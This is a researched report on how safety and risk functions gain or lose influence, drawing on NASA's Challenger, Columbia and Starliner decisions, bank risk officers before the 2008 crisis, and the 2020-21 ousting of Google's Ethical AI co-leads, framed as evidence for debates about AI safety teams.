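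The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way "to accommodate a major customer". The company gained nothing by doing so. The two most senior shuttle officials and the launch director never heard about the engineers' objections. The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit.

### The silent safety program

All these people were engineers and managers. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it called its chapter on them "The Silent Safety Program". Nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the team that ran the final countdown.

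Staffing was part of the reason. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, so headquarters had the equivalent of about a third of one full-time employee on this work. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew, apparently because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" and thought routine flights needed less checking.

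The reporting lines were also flawed. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for launch. Safety staff at Marshall also failed to chart the O-ring damage from flight to flight. Their director admitted that the trend "jumps off the page" once the damage is charted.

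Some of the weakening came from safety staff themselves. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center in Houston submitted a change that ended the requirement for project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to shuttle program managers there. He said he was trying to streamline the system.

Hickson and Hinings's theory of departmental power fits this case better than the sidelining argument, which explains little of it. Launches could go ahead without anything from the safety office. The safety staff were few, worked for the people they were checking, and raised little objection over the O-rings, yet they were still left out of decisions. The commission described no conflict in which they antagonized their colleagues and lost their place.

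### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the Challenger records and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. She called what had happened the "normalization of deviance". A group sees something its design does not allow, studies it, decides the risk is acceptable and carries on. The group then comes to regard the deviation as normal.

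Vaughan found the same sequence again and again. Engineers saw a sign of danger and formally recorded it. They reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched. The February 1984 flight went through every stage, with a problem report, a calculation, a laboratory test and a signed recommendation to fly.

Normalized deviation needs a different remedy from deliberate rule-breaking. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule has a reason to hide it, and an inspector who finds out can stop it. People who have normalized a deviation will show the inspector their paperwork in good faith, so more paperwork won't help. The erosion argument also doesn't require staff to be cowardly or ambitious, because careful people can lower a standard while believing that they are applying it.

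Vaughan's account of normalization doesn't cover everything, because there was also some ordinary rule-breaking. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's managers about the 1985 launch constraint, and it did not. The commission also criticized a tendency at Marshall to contain serious problems instead of reporting them up the chain.

### Could anyone have seen it at the time?

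One objection is that drift is easy to see after an accident. Before the Challenger accident, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. By 2003 NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 shuttle items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. With so many waivers, investigators could probably find one related to the cause of any accident, along with a memo warning about it. No commission investigates the many waivers that never led to an accident.

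The best reply is that several of the signs could be recognized without knowing the outcome. NASA had written down the fail-safe rule in 1977, before any ring burned, and Ray objected that year. The April 1985 erosion exceeded Thiokol's prediction nine months before the accident, and in July Boisjoly warned his company in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill people. Anyone could have compared the current standard with the original one and asked what evidence justified the change. The same check works on other organizations, including Anthropic when it revised its safety policy.

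This reply shows that NASA's standard drifted, but not how often drift ends in disaster. Measuring that rate would require studying the waivers that turned out to be harmless. The rate matters a great deal to a safety team deciding whether one concession is worth fighting over.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

The rule broken before the Columbia accident was as clear as the one for the O-rings. The design requirements said that no debris should come off the critical zone of the shuttle's external fuel tank, which was coated in insulating foam. On the first flight in 1981, debris damaged so many of the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Foam continued to hit shuttles on later flights, but they kept landing safely. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem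 to fix between flights.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off and hit a booster. A NASA photo analysis group recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers declined and instead asked for a study, whose deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images. On January 22 NASA withdrew an inquiry that one of its managers had already made to the Defense Department. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1.

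Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, disputed that she had turned the engineers down. In Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), she said she had never received a formal request. According to The New York Times (2003), she had heard that somebody wanted pictures and spent much of January 22 trying to find out who, but learned nothing.

Both accounts can be partly true. According to a NASA case study (2013), the agency's own procedures should have made the engineers a "Tiger Team" with defined roles and responsibilities. Nobody gave them that status, so they had no clear route to Ham. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had required them to prove that the wing was in danger before they could get the pictures that might have proved it. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof 17 years earlier.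 It is unclear whether pictures would have saved the crew. The board worked out a rescue by a second shuttle that might have succeeded but would have been very risky.

This time safety staff were present. The Debris Assessment Team had more than 30 members, including people from safety, according to a NASA presentation. The board found that safety staff had been largely silent there and in the management meetings, and it attributed their silence to how safety work was funded and organized. After Challenger, NASA had created a safety office at headquarters but given it no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere. Programs such as the shuttle "bought" safety services from NASA's centers, so they paid the people who were supposed to check them. One official at Johnson advised the shuttle program on safety and also prepared headquarters' independent review of the program's safety work, which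 included his own.

Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own analysis, so in meetings they could either approve the engineers' work or argue against people who almost always had more data. This practice was clearly decoupled from NASA's stated policy. NASA had assured the board early on that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem.

### The technical authority

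The board asked for an independent technical authority because it thought better attitudes would not be enough. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements, and a program manager would need its approval to waive one. Safety engineers could then refuse a waiver without having to persuade anyone that a launch was dangerous.

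The board's main model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force launches. Those launches had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the rockets, payloads and budgets also differed.

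The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes. NASA (2004) promised to comply, and by early 2005 it had given the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists outside the programs. This arrangement lasted about a year before Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, moved most of the authority to engineering organizations at the field centers. Their technical authorities still had funding separate from the programs and could still withhold approval, and an engineer who disagreed with a decision could appeal as far as the administrator. But center directors also want their centers to win work from the programs, so the technical authorities were less independent than the board had asked for.

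In June 2006, Griffin showed the limits of that authority when he overruled the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. Both had declined to support the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam on part of the tank still worried them. Griffin argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two men did not appeal. Discovery flew safely. Under this system they had no veto, but their objection went on the record and, unlike Boisjoly's, reached the person who made the decision.

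### Starliner

The next big test with a crew in orbit came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 maneuvering thrusters failed on the approach. Boeing argued that ground tests showed the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but NASA's engineers were not confident that they could predict how the thrusters would behave. On August 24 NASA announced that Starliner would return without its crew. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

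This time the burden of proof was rightly on Boeing to show that the capsule was safe, and when doubt remained, NASA refused to fly the crew home in it. The capsule's safe landing doesn't make that decision a mistake, any more than 24 safe shuttle flights made the O-rings sound. It is hard to know how much credit the technical authority deserves, though. NASA's leaders cited Challenger and Columbia when they explained the decision, and they had another capsule available, which made refusing much easier.

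NASA's later review, released in February 2026 by Jared Isaacman, by then the administrator, was far more critical. He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. Starliner had also had thruster trouble on its two earlier uncrewed flights, and the investigators found that NASA and Boeing had not fully determined the causes before putting people on board. They also found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions. Some staff said that dissenting views were dismissed, and arguments about how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional behavior.

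NASA refused the last step after allowing several earlier ones, which complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate about safety teams. Years of concessions did not leave NASA unable to refuse, and this counts against the erosion argument. But NASA refused only when two people were already in orbit in a capsule that perhaps should not have carried them. A formal right to refuse seems to work best when the danger is obvious and everyone is watching, and less well when the warning is an unexplained thruster problem on a test flight that ended safely.

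### What happened to the engineers who objected

Before the Challenger accident, the strict engineers mostly kept their jobs but achieved little. Ray's memos went unanswered for years, although Marshall eventually accepted his conclusion. Boisjoly's warning in July 1985 helped bring about a task force on the seals, but Thiokol sidelined it by withholding resources. That October, one of its members opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained of delays "by every possible means". It is less clear whether strictness caused this, since he also said that some of the people the task force needed had too much other work.

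The heavier penalties came after the accident, when Boisjoly and his colleague Allan McDonald told the commission what had happened. Thiokol took both men off their previous work, but after members of Congress protested, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the booster joints. Colleagues and neighbors shunned Boisjoly, who suffered from post-traumatic stress and never went back to building rockets. He had argued against the launch as hard as anyone, but his company seems to have punished him for speaking about it in public.

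Fear of losing standing can silence people even when no one punishes them. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, wrote a blunt email saying that pictures of Columbia's wing were needed, but he never sent it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. He also kept quiet at a meeting Ham led, and later said he regretted it.

Scolese and O'Connor refused to support a launch in 2006, with no visible harm to their careers. O'Connor remained head of safety until 2011, and Scolese served as NASA's acting administrator in 2009. They were much more senior than Boisjoly or Rocha, and giving a formal yes or no was part of their job. They also accepted Griffin's decision to launch.

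## Risk officers in banks before the 2008 crisis

Large banks employ people to object to profitable business when it is too risky. The most senior is usually the chief risk officer, who watches for risks of large losses across the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that 40% of the large American banks they studied had such an officer, or someone with equivalent duties, in 1994, and that all of them did by 2008. A lender whose bonus depends on this year's deals may resent a risk officer much as a product manager may resent a safety team. Banks publish their losses every year, so researchers can check whether those with influential risk officers lost less. NASA's two shuttle accidents are too few for such a comparison.

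### Four roles at fifteen banks

For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes surveyed and interviewed risk officers at fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis began. She classified their departments by how many of twelve risk-modelling projects each had completed and how much its chief risk officer took part in strategic decisions.

| Role | What the risk department mainly does | Banks |
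|---|---|---|
| Compliance champion | Keeps up with regulation and maintains the bank's risk policies | 6 |
| Modelling expert | Builds advanced models that add up the bank's measurable risks | 1 |
| Strategic advisor | Uses long experience of what goes wrong to challenge business plans | 4 |
| Strategic controller | Builds risk into the measures of performance that decide which businesses get capital | 4 |

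The eight officers in the last two roles were much more involved in strategy than the rest. They reported to the chief executive or had access to the board, and they felt part of the top team. The controllers trusted their models, while the advisors treated models as rough indicators and relied more on their own judgment, so officers could gain a say in strategy in at least two ways.

Mikes also described a dilemma that resembles the disagreement over AI safety teams. A risk officer who relies too much on regulation may lose credibility as someone worth consulting about the business, but one who gets too close to the business may become worse at policing it. The first danger differs a little from the sidelining argument, because the officer loses credibility by giving a weak reason, even if they rarely object. A lender who hears that a loan breaks a rule still doesn't know whether it is a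 bad loan. Some officers found that large compliance projects produced a bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk.

Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, found a similar trade-off in a longer study of seven banks. Some risk departments kept extending measurement into new areas. This gave them independence and recognized expertise, but they seemed to have little to contribute on strategic dangers that nobody could measure. Others relied on judgment and scenarios, and appear to have deliberately blurred the line between themselves and the business to influence its decisions.

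The eight officers' involvement doesn't show that they made their banks safer. Mikes scored it from their own answers about activities such as internal consulting and checking acquisitions, and she didn't ask whether they had ever stopped a deal. One of the eight helped decide that the bank should enter the Chinese market and then helped it buy a stake in a Chinese bank. That officer had a say, but would have found it awkward to object to the purchase later. Mikes declined to link the officers' roles to losses in the crisis, which was still going on when she wrote. She identified the banks only by number, so outsiders can't easily make the link either.

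### Toolmaking

*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks. It examines their personal connections with decision makers and their "toolmaking", meaning how they adopted, used and reworked instruments such as reports. It concludes that earlier research had paid too much attention to reporting lines and relationships, and too little to tools.

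The same researchers described two British banks under the names Saxon and Anglo in a magazine article, *How experts gain influence* (2013). On paper the two risk departments had equal influence. In practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people outside Anglo's own specialties noticed what its department did. Saxon's risk managers did four things consistently, and Anglo's were good at only some of them:

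- They looked inside and outside the bank for important problems that a risk manager could help with, without waiting for someone to ask.
- They turned their expertise into tools, such as a quarterly risk report.
- They took advice from business managers about the tools but kept control of the design.
- They made sure that people who were not risk specialists could understand the results.

CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a study by Harvard and London School of Economics researchers of a risk manager at an unnamed British bank. She sent out 10,000 booklets explaining her department's view of risk throughout the bank, and later introduced scenario planning and an early warning system. Executives began to use these tools in quarterly reviews of division heads' performance. The researchers thought this worked only because the tools served something top management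 already cared about, and because the risk staff stayed in the room to interpret them.

Risk managers can make tools that executives use regularly, instead of relying on goodwill each time they object. Once executives expect a risk report every quarter, the risk manager doesn't have to ask for a hearing each time. In Hickson and Hinings's terms, the department has made its work central, because the quarterly review can't easily go ahead without it. An AI safety team could similarly build a test whose results product managers check before they plan a launch.

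The method can also let standards drift. Business managers are more likely to use a tool they helped to shape, but they may shape it to give fewer warnings. Saxon's risk managers kept control of the design, which should have limited this. But the article's measure of success was how widely their department was involved, and it doesn't compare the two banks' losses.

### Did influential risk officers reduce losses?

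Ellul and Yerramilli tried to answer this with an index of how strong each bank's risk management was. It combines six facts about a bank in a given year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee responsible for risk had an independent director with experience in finance
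- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

They combined the six items into an index using principal component analysis, which chooses the weights so that the index captures as much of the items' shared variation as possible. The index measures rank, pay and board attention, but not how strict the officer was or how often the officer objected.

The sample was the 72 publicly listed banks among the 100 largest in the United States, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index went with about 11% less tail risk.

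Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers, in which case the caution could explain both the officer's high rank and the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli studied how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which hit some of them much harder than others. The worst-hit banks did not strengthen their risk controls the most, and their controls stayed weaker than other banks' for years. This suggests that banks did not learn from the bad experience and that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed, which strengthens the concern that caution explains both the rank and the losses.

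Ellul and Yerramilli tried in two main ways to separate the effect of strong controls from that of a bank's own caution. They compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in caution between banks. In that comparison, a rise of one standard deviation in the index of risk controls went with 13% less tail risk the next year, equivalent to the average falling from 4.7% to about 4.1%. They also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, because those banks' reforms should have little to do with its own appetite for risk. The link with lower tail risk remained. They still think that strong controls and cautious preferences both play a part and are very hard to separate.

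Two of their other results make the officer look less important. When they split the index in two, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. They also found no clear evidence that strong risk departments had kept banks away from the risky mortgage-backed securities at the center of the crisis, because the link disappeared once they accounted for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks.

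The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later provided something closer to an experiment by forcing many American banks to create a board risk committee, and the larger ones to appoint a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with those just below. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one of the comparisons gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

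This is more compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's findings than it seems. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give the officer very little power, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues test the effect of having a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli test the effect of having a well-paid, senior one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research finding that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board. But a safety team that exists mainly because outsiders expect one is probably more like the risk officers in their study than those at the best banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample.

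Banks' holdings of new and untested financial derivatives rose sharply after they appointed chief risk officers. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) gives two reasons why a risk officer could increase risk-taking. First, the officers aimed to get the highest return for a given level of risk, and derivatives seemed to help. Pernell says in an American Sociological Association press release that these officers "rebranded themselves" and tried to bring risk up to the edge of the allowable limits instead of keeping it low. The second reason is what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people feel freer to take chances after doing something responsible. Other managers may have relaxed because the bank now had somebody to look after risk.

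The first of these is close to the erosion argument, but the officers seem to have brought the weaker standard with them, so they may not have made a series of concessions. Moral licensing is more troubling for strict teams because it doesn't require the risk officer to concede anything. Colleagues may take more risks just because they know the officer is there, and the officer then has to offset the added harm before the bank is any safer.

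### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank. *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reproduces a memo in which Moore said he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. James Crosby, the chief executive, removed him in 2004. According to Moore, the person who replaced him came from sales and had never been a risk manager.

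Crosby later gave a parliamentary inquiry a different account of the dismissal. Fraser's *HBOS whistleblower hits back at James Crosby's claims* describes an interview in which Moore called that account "a total misrepresentation". The accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's allegations and did not uphold them. Moore pointed out to the Sunday Herald that KPMG was also the bank's auditor, which gave it a reason not to upset the management.

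The dispute is partly about whether Moore or the bank was the problem. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that Moore told the inquiry that people who checked others' work at HBOS met with threatening and unpleasant behavior. If this happened to risk and compliance staff generally, Moore's own manner can't be the whole explanation. He also said that risk staff had to take their concerns to executives who were responsible for growth and therefore had a reason to ignore them.

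HBOS needed a government bailout in the 2008 crisis. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in April 2013 that the bank had been "an accident waiting to happen". According to the UK Parliament's summary of the report (2013), losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding. The commission put the main responsibility jointly on former chief executive James Crosby, his successor Andy Hornby and the chairman, Dennis Stevenson. According to Reuters' *UK lawmakers call for ban on ex bosses for HBOS failure*, the commission also said the regulator should consider banning the bank's former bosses from the industry.

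These findings support Moore's warning about growth. They give less support to his complaint about the sales culture, which mainly concerned the retail business, because the commission blamed other divisions for the losses that brought the bank down.

HBOS also allows a rough comparison with less confrontational staff. The bank kept a risk department for four years after Moore left. The people in it kept their positions but did not stop the lending that ruined the bank, as one would expect if the erosion argument is right. The comparison is imperfect because the commission found that the later heads of risk lacked expertise in risk and that the department had low status compared with the operating divisions. HBOS did not have a risk officer who was both tactful and highly skilled, and such a person might have done better.

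### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

Madelyn Antoncic became head of risk at the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2002. The magazine *CFO* reports that she expanded her department to 170 people, 50 of whom joined in 2005, and that *Risk* magazine named her Risk Manager of the Year in 2006. *CFO* also reports, citing a book by Mark Williams, that she got into trouble for warning the chief executive, Dick Fuld, that the company was "too risky".

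Lehman limited the size of any single transaction. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner of the bank's collapse, told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that management decided in late 2006 to disregard these limits because they had kept the bank out of profitable deals. Lehman then completed dozens of transactions far above the limits. By the summer of 2007, some executives worried that the bank could not fund everything it had promised to buy. Ian Lowitt, a senior officer, wrote, "In case we ever forget; this is why one has concentration limits". According to International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits*, Valukas also found that Lehman consciously took on more risk as the mortgage crisis developed, hoping to profit while others retreated.

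In December 2007 Lehman moved Antoncic to a new post on financial market policy. Its chief financial officer, Chris O'Meara, took over risk management, as RTTNews' *Lehman shifts CFO Chris O'Meara to head global risk management* reports. Lehman went bankrupt in September 2008.

The order of events suggests that Antoncic did not lose her influence by being difficult. Management may well have moved her because of her warning, but it had set aside the transaction limits about a year earlier, when she still had her title and a large staff and had recently won a major award. Valukas attributed the decision to set them aside to lost profit, and a more agreeable risk officer would have faced the same pressure. Lehman is also a clear example of decoupling, since its written limits made it look like a much more careful bank than it was.

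Like NASA's O-ring waivers, both cases are well known only because they ended badly.

### What the law now requires

Regulators have since tried to give the role more protection. Under the Dodd-Frank rules that Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe, a large American bank's chief risk officer must have experience evaluating risk and report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. This lets the officer reach directors without going through the people responsible for growth, which Moore said he could not do.

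In 2014, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued stricter standards that have helped to establish the role of head of risk, according to Legal Dive. They require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of a large bank's head of risk, so a chief executive can no longer remove one alone. Since 2013, European Union law has similarly barred banks from removing their head of risk without the approval of the directors who supervise management.

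Britain put more emphasis on personal responsibility. It adopted a senior managers regime on the parliamentary commission's recommendation, making named executives, including the chief risk officer, answerable for their areas. Enforcement had been timid before that. The Treasury Committee heard that staff at the old regulator had avoided cases against senior bankers, largely because they feared losing. Personal liability gives a risk officer a strong reason to put objections in writing and other executives a reason to take them seriously. It may also make the job less attractive to people who expect executives to overrule them.

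These rules probably would not have saved Moore. He already held a post that the regulator required HBOS to have, and Crosby removed him anyway. Requiring the board's approval would have helped only if the directors had been willing to defy their chief executive, and the commission blamed the board as well as management for the bank's failure. At Lehman, the chief executive also chaired the board. Antoncic's more basic problem was that management did not keep to the transaction limits, and no rule about dismissal would have changed that.

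A legal requirement to have a chief risk officer doesn't guarantee that a bank has one. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, went without one for about eight months in 2022, although it had more than $200 billion in assets, well above the size at which American law requires the position.

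## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2021

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Eleven weeks later Google fired the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. People who think strict safety teams lose their influence often point to this case. Gebru and Mitchell were fighting over whether they could publish, which is an important difference from the banking cases, where Moore and Antoncic had warned that their banks were taking too much risk.

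### The team before the dispute

Mitchell started the team in late 2017, and Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. It had about a dozen members and belonged to Google Brain, the company's best-known AI lab. Its main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted it to shape Google's products. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes three occasions on which it did:

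- Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to assume that an engineer was a "he". After a team member had a quiet chat with an engineer on the project, Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns.
- In January 2019 the team introduced Model Cards, which record the conditions under which an algorithm works well or badly. Google's cloud division adopted them.
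- The team helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures, and to offer it only to media customers it had vetted. Microsoft and Amazon sold much broader services, so Google was giving up possible revenue.

The face-recognition decision is the best evidence of the team's influence, because the company gave something up by making it. The team achieved all this without formal authority. Model Cards worked much like the risk reports that made the risk managers at "Saxon" influential, and the team gave them a neutral name so that other departments would accept them. Still, Mitchell sometimes had to write the code for a safeguard herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work.

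### What the paper argued

In the fall of 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and three members of their team wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of her students. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) examined large language models, which learn to produce text from statistical patterns in huge collections of writing. The title compares such a model to a parrot that repeats offensive language without knowing what it implies. The paper contained no new experiments but drew on earlier studies of the energy that training consumes and of biases that are hard to find in datasets too large to document.

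"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made fairly mild recommendations. It recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs first, choose and document their data carefully instead of taking everything on the web, and check before building a model that it fits their goals and the values of the people it affects. It also recommended that researchers explore directions other than ever larger models. An academic who read the paper after its submission called it "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected people to find it boring. But Google was already using the language model BERT in its search engine, and MIT Technology Review (2020) described this line of research as core to the company's business, so even a mild suggestion to look beyond larger models was commercially awkward.

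Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, thought the paper was poor work. In a staff email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, he complained that the authors had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He later said that one of the environmental figures was "off by close to a factor of a hundred". Gebru defended the citation, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Even if Dean was right about the figure, authors usually revise their papers in response to such criticism.

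### How the two leaders lost their jobs

About a week before Thanksgiving, an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by November 27. On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws from a document he was not allowed to send her. She replied the next day with six pages of comments and asked how she could revise the paper. On November 30, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm she would comply. Gebru then complained on Twitter of "censorship and intimidation" against AI ethics researchers.

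Gebru sent two emails on December 1. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after making sure that her departure would not destabilize her team. The second email went to an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. She suggested they think about outside pressure, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus.

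Gebru had offered to resign at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Kacholia rejected them on December 2 and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing parts of the second email as conduct unfit for a Google manager. Google said it had accepted a resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Gebru had followed the rules. According to Dean, the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing anything, and had sent drafts to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts can be true, since she could have given colleagues informal notice without allowing two weeks for formal review.

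Mitchell thought discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal and, according to Simonite's sources, wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on January 20, 2021 and fired her on February 19. In Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about inequality and Gebru's firing. Many employers would dismiss someone for moving confidential files, whatever the person's views on AI. Google might also have been more willing to fire her because she had spent weeks criticizing it in public.

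Google failed to stop the paper, which appeared in March 2021, but it did get its employees' names removed. Mitchell, who said the company had ordered her name removed, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In a talk with the same title as the paper, Bender (2021) credited three collaborators who were not on the published list.

### In what sense they were uncompromising

Of the four meanings of "uncompromising", a strict standard for harm fits this case worst. Nobody was asking Google to cancel or delay a product. Gebru had asked how to revise the paper and was prepared to take her name off it, but she held firm on procedure and would not accept a secret review.

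Gebru often objected, though mostly to how Google treated women and Black employees. She joined a staff walkout two months after arriving, and in 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document on the treatment of women in the research teams.

The sidelining argument's warning about manner fits Gebru better. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm" and that some colleagues avoided her or certain topics for fear of an argument. Gebru acknowledged that speaking out had made her enemies. She also said one heated dispute in the summer of 2020 had been productive because it made people pay attention to the experiences of women at Google.

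Both leaders also took their complaints outside the company, mainly on Twitter. Their case therefore provides some evidence about how open conflict with an employer hurts a team's influence, but very little about whether demanding safer products does.

### The protest and Google's response

By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review. The remaining members of her team asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. David Baker, a director who had worked at Google for 16 years, resigned over her treatment. Bengio also left for Apple.

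Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Google finished an internal investigation of Gebru's exit in February and did not release the findings. In an email quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*, Dean apologized for not handling the situation "with more sensitivity", but Gebru did not get her job back.

The company also promised to change how it reviewed research. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a staff meeting at which Dean admitted that the rules for "sensitive topics" were confusing. Managers there said a questionnaire would sort projects by risk and most papers would need no extra vetting. However, a Google source told Simonite that lawyers and product teams would have more say over sensitive or commercially important work. These changes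 could make review more predictable without giving researchers more freedom.

Alex Hanna, a scientist on the Ethical AI team who left in February 2022, said that getting a paper approved was still slow and arbitrary and depended heavily on the reviewer. Hanna and Dylan Baker, an engineer on the team, joined an independent research institute that Gebru had founded. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google declined to say whether it had changed the review process.

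### What became of the responsible AI teams

In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI, including Gebru and Mitchell's. Three months later, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) reported that Croak's team would double to 200 researchers over the coming years.

It is hard to tell whether Croak's team alone reached the promised 200 people. Hanna told Tech Brew in 2022 that it "definitely" had not, and Google refused to provide figures. In *Lift as you lead*, an article on Google's blog, Jana (2022) put the combined size of Croak's team and a separate one called Responsible Innovation at more than 200.

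The researchers' power matters more than their number. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organization, told Tech Brew that product teams didn't have to ask the organization for an ethics review. If his colleagues couldn't convince a team that ethics would improve its product, the team carried on without them. Some groups did ask for reviews, including YouTube's, which heard from customers when things went wrong. Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, said bringing the teams together had given them more visibility with senior management and made it easier to work with other departments. Both could be right, but on Lemoine's account the larger organization still had no formal authority, much like Shah's safety team at Google DeepMind today.

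Google then reorganized these groups several times. In early 2024, Jen Gennai, the founder of Responsible Innovation, left, and 90% of her team moved to a trust and safety group in the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. That April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the research division's responsible AI teams would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI developer. The move brought them closer to the people who build its models.

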